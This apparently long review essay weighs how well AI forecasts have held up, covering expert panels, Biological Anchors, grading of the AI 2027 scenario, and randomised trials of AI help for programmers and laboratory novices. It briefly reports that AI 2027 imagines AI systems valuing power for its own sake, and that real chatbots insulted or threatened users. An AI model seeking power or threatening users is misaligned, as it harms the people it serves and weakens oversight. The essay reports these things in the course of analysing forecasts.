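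For one question, readers gave a range for the share of other participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that at most half of these ranges can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be. For example, if half of a group answers "60 to 80 per cent" and the other half "85 to 95 per cent", no single number lies in both ranges, so at least half the group must be wrong. If the readers had been well calibrated, about 90 per cent of their ranges would contain the answer. Anyone unsure could have given a range of "0 to 100", which would certainly contain it.

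Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. His readers volunteered and had no prize to win, so they may have been careless. But the energy experts in Meng's study, who were answering as professionals, also gave ranges that were too narrow.

### The continuing expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is surveying AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month for three years through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Many of the questions cover only the next year or two, so the results should eventually show which group forecasts AI best.

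Its working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports some of the early forecasts. The median expert expected AI to use 7 per cent of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time of the survey, and to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours, about four times as much. The experts disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

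Some of the LEAP panel's questions will resolve according to what the panel later decides, so panellists have to predict other people's opinions, which may differ from their own view of what will happen. Early on, readers complained in the comments beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* that the institute's report had misdescribed one such question, and they thanked the institute for correcting the report.

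Some of the panel's forecasts can now be checked, and several were too low. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with events in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples:

- **Length of tasks.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI fails more than one time in five. Most panellists expected three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April.
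- **Use at work.** Most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7 per cent.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
- **Programming.** Todd's own forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest problems, was 23 per cent by the end of 2026. This was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, and AI reached 53 per cent a year early.

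Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Within about a year of that survey, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems. Mathematicians are still checking it, which could take years, but Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

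In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

### Testing Todd's comparison

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says his own forecasts were better than most. Three of his formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the two that missed were much too low.

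His choice of forecasts favours this conclusion in one respect. Many of them were for the end of 2026, and he was writing in October. Early grading is misleading here too, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong at any time, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 is too high, but it couldn't yet be counted as a miss.

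This means that the share of underestimates in his list is probably higher now than it will be when all the forecasts are due, although the forecasts that AI has already beaten were still too low. He also mentions a success that gets less attention: most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

How accurate company leaders seem depends even more on which of their predictions one picks. As a rule of thumb, Todd says that what they predicted would happen in six months usually happened in six to eighteen. A prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, supports this rule well. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as expecting AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, and Todd counts him among the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics.

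The same collection includes a 2025 prediction by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, that by 2026 AI would probably do any job on a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. That is hard to reconcile with how little employment has changed, although employers can be slow to use existing technology. In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

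AI Forecast Ledger, a small anonymous website that grades well-known predictions, reaches almost the opposite verdict from Todd's. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026, with one success (the olympiad gold medal) and four failures. The failures include Musk's prediction, OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by then. The site says it looks for the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so its 20 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how accurately company leaders predict in general.

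Todd's rule is also very lenient. It accepts a six-month prediction that comes true after eighteen months, three times as long as predicted, whereas Fye's team would have allowed an error of about two months. Musk's prediction is listed in the ledger as a failure, but with the same threefold extension it would remain open until roughly the end of 2027.

But the experts' errors were just as large by this measure. Todd forecast that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath in about sixteen months, and it passed that score in about four. So he was too slow by a factor of four, while the leaders, by his account, were too fast by a factor of up to three. FrontierMath is an extreme case, and the leaders' predictions were mostly too vague to score as strictly. Still, Todd is probably right that the leaders were closer than the experts on benchmarks and mathematics, though they look much worse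 on AI replacing workers.

Even a clear prediction can come true and still mislead people about its effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI did write 90 per cent of code. By that estimate, someone who took Amodei's prediction to mean that software companies would get ten times as much done would have been wrong even if the prediction had come true.

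Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is nearly due. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The Redwood Research post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the forecast precise enough to check and explains why its author is sceptical. The forecast will be a better test of company leaders' foresight than most of their remarks because it is an official written statement with a date.

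### Whether the errors always point the same way

Most of the recent errors are underestimates, but there was little sign of this bias before 2021, so it seems unwise to correct for it by expecting faster progress than any expert does. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that users expected progress too soon. Forecasters showed no bias on 34 questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020. The errors of researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey also roughly cancelled out, while researchers in the 2022 survey were much too cautious.

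Forecasters' errors vary with the kind of question as well as the period. They have tended to underestimate benchmark scores and to overestimate public concern and the amount of published research. They also badly underestimated revenue, which depends on customers finding AI worth paying for, so their underestimates were not limited to test results.

Todd's explanation for his own errors fits the evidence better. In early 2025 he knew that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but not whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Forecasters who hedge like this will underestimate progress when it speeds up and overestimate it when it slows down. This would explain why they missed the jump on MATH and the growth in revenue, and why respondents to the 2025 survey, who had already seen o3, did so well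 on FrontierMath. But Todd's explanation came after the fact, and it would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict the direction of the next error.

Extending the newer trend isn't a simple remedy either, because a forecaster has to choose how to extend it. If a score rises from 10 to 20 per cent in a year, adding the same amount gives 30 the next year, and doubling gives 40. Todd thinks he went wrong partly by adding, since a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as one from 10 to 20 on the scale where progress has been steady. But scores can't keep doubling, because they can't exceed 100 per cent, and people who expected a rapid climb to the top on SWE-bench Verified forecast scores that were too high.

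In November 2026, METR analyzed how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's own research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. The result surprised some of METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which just reaches the bottom of METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR had to leave some of its evidence out of the published version.

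This is one of the few results that bear on a forecast about how AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that one wave of LEAP questions was designed around the idea that AI could speed up its own development. If METR is right, this is already happening, and people who forecast the result without considering it missed part of the cause.

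In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reaches a very different conclusion, using data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* implied. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, had already put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75 per cent. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

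Naam's and METR's findings don't contradict each other, though they studied different companies, and four months of one company's data can't settle the question. Models can be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while the length of real project they can handle grows slowly. If so, a forecaster who extended the benchmark trend would underestimate the scores and overestimate how long a project the models could handle.

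## Timeline models and written scenarios

Timeline models and written scenarios make it easier to tell which belief behind a failed forecast was wrong, which is often hard with surveys and tournaments. A timeline model calculates a date from stated assumptions, such as how fast companies will buy computers. A written scenario describes the next few years in order, with figures along the way. Both include claims about how AI will develop as well as when, so readers can check the parts separately, often years before the forecast date.

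### How Biological Anchors works

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra released in 2020 while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Scott Alexander explains and reviews it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

Cotra's central idea was that AGI will arrive when someone can afford enough compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

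Nobody knew how much computation AGI would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, the "anchors" of the title. One was the human brain, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had used for forecasts decades earlier. If a brain performs a certain number of operations per second, a machine as capable as a person might need about the same. But a machine that can only imitate a person for one second isn't much use, and learning to plan further ahead takes more training, so Cotra made separate estimates for tasks lasting seconds, weeks and years. A much higher anchor was all the computation that animals' brains had done during evolution. For this she counted only nematodes, which are tiny worms, because there are so many of them that other animals hardly affect the total. She then weighted the anchors and combined them.

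She then estimated how fast the supply of compute would grow. Companies can spend more on it, and each dollar can buy more as chips improve. Better methods can also reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters multiply compute by the gain from algorithmic progress to get effective compute. If a company has twice as much compute as last year, and its new methods need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold.

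In Cotra's model, AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the amount required. The model's median date for AGI was 2053, but two years later Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040. Alexander reports that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### The inputs against later data

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected since. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra. His comparison divides the yearly growth in effective compute into four factors:

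- **Willingness to spend:** how much more money companies put into chips and data centres.
- **Price:** how much more compute a dollar buys.
- **Length of training:** how much longer companies keep their chips working on one leading model.
- **Algorithmic progress:** how much less compute the newer methods need.

Multiplying the first three gives the growth in physical compute, and including algorithmic progress gives the growth in effective compute.

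According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and price, so they more or less foresaw the enormous construction of data centres in the years that followed. They left out the length of training, which also grew. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI later estimated it at about 200 per cent, which means training became three times as efficient every year. Alexander says that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year overall, and that it grew 10.7-fold.

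A difference like that has a large effect on the date. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁵ operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. If effective compute multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

which gives these results:

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
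| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

By these figures, algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error. Alexander draws the same conclusion and says that correcting this one number would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones.

But the 3.6 figure is doubtful. Alexander's review also uses it for Epoch AI's estimate of growth in physical compute alone, and Crox gives the original growth in Davidson's model as about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years from 2020, which gives 2050, much nearer to Cotra's actual median than the 2042 implied by 3.6. If the original figure was 2.5, the two errors would also be almost equally important, since correcting only physical compute cuts the wait from 30 years to 18, and correcting only algorithmic progress cuts it to 16.

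Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The new growth rates alone move its date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from Crox's assumption that AI systems of late 2024 could already do a few per cent of the work of AI research. If they could, full automation needs far less compute than Davidson thought. Crox admits that this assumption is hard to base on data, so the 2030 date rests partly on a new guess.

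### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was low

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that recognise images. They measured how much compute successive programs needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed about 44 times less. The compute required had halved roughly every 16 months, so efficiency rose by about 68 per cent a year.

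She then slowed this rate down because she expected slower progress towards AGI. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score that large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody can do this for a machine that does not exist yet. She also thought that AGI might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that others might reasonably speed the rate up instead.

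Her adjustment explains only about a third of the gap between 30 and 200 per cent, measured in yearly doublings. Most of the error was already in the evidence she adjusted. Alexander writes that later research found that rates of algorithmic progress differed about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to save compute.

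This also means that the 200 per cent figure isn't settled. Epoch AI still uses a rate of about threefold a year, but attributes it to better data as well as new training techniques. A forecaster has to choose a measure of performance to estimate how much compute a new method saves, and a different measure can give a very different answer. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, still builds its model on effective compute, but writes that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Anyone who repeats Cotra's calculation today has better data than she did, but the same input could still be badly wrong.

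### How much credit the model deserves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's approach. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. He thought AI might need a change like the one aeroplanes needed in 1900, when nobody could have built a working one by spending more on existing designs. He also argued that if current methods would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. He therefore expected AGI sooner than Cotra forecast.

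Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date but, so far, wrong about the reason. No new method had replaced deep learning by early 2026, and progress had come largely from more compute. He notes that in 2024 companies began to let models work longer on each answer, but he thinks this change was too small to count as the one Yudkowsky expected.

One reply to Alexander is that Yudkowsky meant exactly this kind of change. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times more training compute than the one before, while outside estimates suggest that GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4. On this view, much of the improvement came from a source Cotra had not included. A defender of Cotra answered that letting a model think longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long. What counts as a new method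 is partly a matter of taste. But Cotra's model covered training compute, so she should get less credit for progress that came from using more compute after training.

The same critic objects to how Cotra combined her anchors. Alexander says that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, would hardly change the result. The critic replies that an anchor as strange as the nematodes is a reason to distrust the process that produced the others. An average of guesses is useful only if some of them are connected to the truth. Alexander admits that the anchors may have worked by luck.

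The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model can depend almost entirely on one or two inputs, and this objection has held up better. He was mainly worried about Cotra's assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, which has not been a problem so far. But he added in passing that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related complaint that Cotra used single values rather than ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. This made the final range of dates too narrow, and her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median. The energy experts in Meng's study and Carlini's readers were overconfident in the same way.

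All of these verdicts assume that the 2050s date was wrong. It probably was, but the evidence is that other forecasters now expect AGI sooner, and they may also be wrong. Researchers can check the supply of compute every year, but they can't check how much AGI requires until people agree that it exists. METR's measurements help a little. By early 2026 AI could do many tasks that take people an hour or more, and hardly anyone thought this was AGI, so the anchor based on tasks lasting seconds was too low. Alexander doubts that AGI will need to handle tasks lasting years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones, which is a reasonable argument but also a forecast.

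### The scenario *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed story that begins in mid-2025, working out each period from the one before it. A fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research. During 2027, its systems go from doing all of the company's coding to being superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

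The title of *AI 2027* has misled people about the date. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that they kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The AI 2027 team also didn't expect every detail to come true. In the scenario, AI systems acquire dangerous goals by coming to value for its own sake what is useful for almost any purpose, such as power. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team gave this perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance, because any exact claim about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right. A scenario with hundreds of such details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so judging it fairly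 means checking how far events depart from it and whether the departures affect its main argument.

### How the authors computed the pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events up to the end of that year. For each figure they estimated a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the story. If something took ten months that takes six in the story, the pace is 0.6. These are some of the results:

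| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of about 65 per cent depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly growing on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. They instead averaged within each category first, so that compute counted only once, because they thought compute less important than what AI could do with it. This sensible choice lowered their own score to between 58 and 66 per cent.

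The result for METR's time horizons, which measure how long a coding task AI can complete, is harder to interpret because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a corrected path from the original model. Someone grading the model would use 1.04, but someone grading the forecast that readers saw in April 2025 should use 0.66.

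By far the lowest score, a pace of 17 per cent, was for "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a critic at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, a co-author of the scenario explains that the figure comes mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. Suppose the forecasters had thought that AI made research 20 per cent faster in early 2025 and would make it 40 per cent faster by the end of the year. If the true figures were 10 and 20 per cent, the benefit doubled as predicted, but only reached the level they had assumed for the start of the year. They had published the scenario before METR released the results of a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. In comments under the grading, the AI Futures Project says that this arguably makes the score unfairly harsh.

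Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The scenario has AI assistants that can order food or go through a budget but struggle to attract many users, which describes ChatGPT's agent of July 2025 fairly well. It also has coding agents that save programmers hours or days, and these did spread quickly. The scenario's leading model is great at helping with AI research. Real systems helped a good deal with coding but much less with other parts, though the authors note that they had not predicted AI would be great at all of it. In the scenario, there are no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted or threatened users unprompted. The authors mention a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

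This part of the grading is more lenient, with verdicts such as "seems correct" and no fixed rule for what counts as a failure. Some of the predictions were also easy. For example, the scenario explains at length how companies train a model to predict text and then to follow written principles, but the authors acknowledge that companies were already doing this when the scenario was published.

The AI 2027 team graded its own work, as Kurzweil did, but there is little sign that it was lenient. It published its calculations, reported the error in its graph and preferred the method of averaging that gave the lower result. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent assessment, was more favourable, placing events in autumn 2025 only about a month behind the scenario, or at roughly 80 per cent of its pace.

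A single figure for pace can also be used to estimate when the story's later events would happen. The story's 2027 begins 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the events of early 2027 would happen around the end of that year. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the date to mid-2028. This projection assumes that events will follow the story's course, only later, and accurate forecasts of revenue or benchmarks for 2025 are weak evidence for that.

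### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the increase may come from grading a different list of predictions. The group dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had done poorly, but also some of the compute predictions. The scenario's largest error was now about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the group used. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had made the same kind of mistake.

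*AI 2027* was more clearly wrong about what the Chinese government would do. In the story, the government brings the country's AI companies together in mid-2026 and puts great effort into getting compute, but the group had seen no sign of this. The scenario was more accurate about the technical gap. It has Chinese models six months behind American ones, and the actual gap was about seven months.

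The group also published a new version of its timeline model in August. It forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One method extends the growth in coding uplift. If programmers now work U times as fast thanks to AI, and the extra speed, U − 1, doubles every d months, then the wait until they work T times as fast is

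d × log₂((T − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. These values give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028. If the current uplift were instead 1.04, the lowest figure in a METR study and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the wait would be 44 months, until 2030. One poorly measured input can therefore move the forecast by years, as it can in Cotra's model.

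The group also made forecasts from company revenue and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have favoured values that fit what they already believed.

That confidence looked misplaced less than three months later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.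 Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 per cent.

If that is right, this part of the scenario is now five months ahead of schedule. In February, *AI 2027* had scored worst on uplift. Some of the reversal must come from how hard uplift is to measure, but it also shows that a pace calculated from one year's data is of little use for predicting the next year's.

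The authors changed their forecasts sharply. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that would let a company do without its human researchers. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Their forecasts got later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, for instance, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

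There are good reasons for caution about the latest change. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and that much of this evidence was ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also thinks many people are reacting to news they should have taken into account months ago. The forecasts may also be hard to score, because the AI Futures Project now makes them conditional on companies moving as fast as they technically can. If companies slow down on purpose, as the head of Anthropic urged in 2026, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong.

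### An earlier scenario about 2026

Most of the important claims in *AI 2027* are still open, but Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 whose last year is nearly over. *What 2026 Looks Like* covers 2022 to 2026 year by year and makes several claims about method. He expected the successors of GPT-3 to be larger networks of the same basic type that could handle images as well as text, and companies did build these. He also expected developers to lose interest in making models bigger and to concentrate on letting them run for longer before answering. This describes well the reasoning models that OpenAI and its rivals released from late 2024.

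He was less accurate about how developers would use the extra time. He imagined "bureaucracies", structures designed by people in which many models and other programs have separate jobs. The first large gains came instead from training a single model to write out a long chain of reasoning. Teams of AI agents became common later, so he was wrong mainly about which method would succeed first. Few other forecasts from before ChatGPT were as specific about method and as close to correct, although people might not remember the scenario if it had failed.

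Kokotajlo was less accurate about propaganda. In his story, AI makes it far more powerful, but Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* co-author as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

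## Forecasts of AI's effects in use

A forecaster can foresee what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about what it changes, as Kokotajlo was about propaganda. Effects are also harder to check than capabilities, because AI is rarely the only thing changing. If half of translators leave the profession, low pay or a recession may be part of the reason. Researchers can avoid this problem with a randomised trial, in which they choose at random which people or tasks get AI and compare the results with the rest. Forecasters predicted the results of two such trials, which provide the cleanest evidence on whether experts foresee AI's effects.

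### Programmers working with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The sixteen programmers who took part all regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had an average of five years' experience with their project, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

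Each programmer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. AI was then allowed or forbidden for each job at random, with equal odds. The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

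METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It described the study and the projects to them in detail and offered them money for accuracy. The economists expected AI to cut the time the jobs took by 39 per cent, the machine-learning experts by 38 per cent and the programmers by 24 per cent. The jobs instead took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI.

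This figure is rough because the study had only 16 programmers, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. But the experts would have been badly wrong even if AI had made no difference. The programmers didn't notice the slowdown either, and estimated afterwards that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. They were good at judging which jobs would be long (their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), so their mistake was specifically about AI.

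The experts had some reason for optimism, because programmers in two earlier experiments had finished 21 and 56 per cent faster with AI. But those experiments used artificial tasks. One task was to write a very basic web server, which AI models had probably seen many times in training. The experts may have expected similar gains on large, old projects, even though METR had described the projects to them.

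Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they call this analysis speculative. The programmers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The models did worse in large, complicated projects, and they lacked the unwritten rules that the programmers had learned over the years. Their output was also unreliable, and the programmers accepted less than 44 per cent of it and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning it up. The programmers also expected too much of AI, so they probably used it on jobs where it didn't help. Most of these explanations would not apply to a beginner or a small new project.

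METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with better tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. The original programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger and that its own data are unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

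The experts' forecast may describe 2026 better than early 2025. Being a year early would be a much smaller mistake than being wrong about what AI does to experienced programmers, but the second experiment can't show which mistake the experts made. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which will make forecasts of its effect harder to score.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

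Biology experts have underestimated AI on a test, and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most of them expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

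The laboratory result comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to learn the kinds of task involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received training only in safety and in how to use a language model.

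The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use. Of the 76 people who had only the internet, 5 did so, compared with 4 of the 77 who also had AI. The difference is far too small to show that AI had an effect.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts of this result from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The figures below are medians, except the one Active Site assumed when deciding how many people it needed.

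| Forecaster | Success with internet only | Success with AI too | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists know this work best, but their percentages were the furthest from the truth. The biosecurity experts' percentages were closer, and the superforecasters' were closer still. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, the groups came out in the same order more than 75 per cent of the time.

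But the virologists' error was mostly in their forecast of how novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. To get a less noisy estimate of AI's effect, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied success on the three core tasks by about 1.3, almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply. The model's range runs from 0.7 to 2.4, so it doesn't rule out the doubling that the superforecasters expected.

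So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial shows much more clearly that the forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed. Their median forecast of 27 per cent would have meant about 21 people succeeding in the AI group, but four did.

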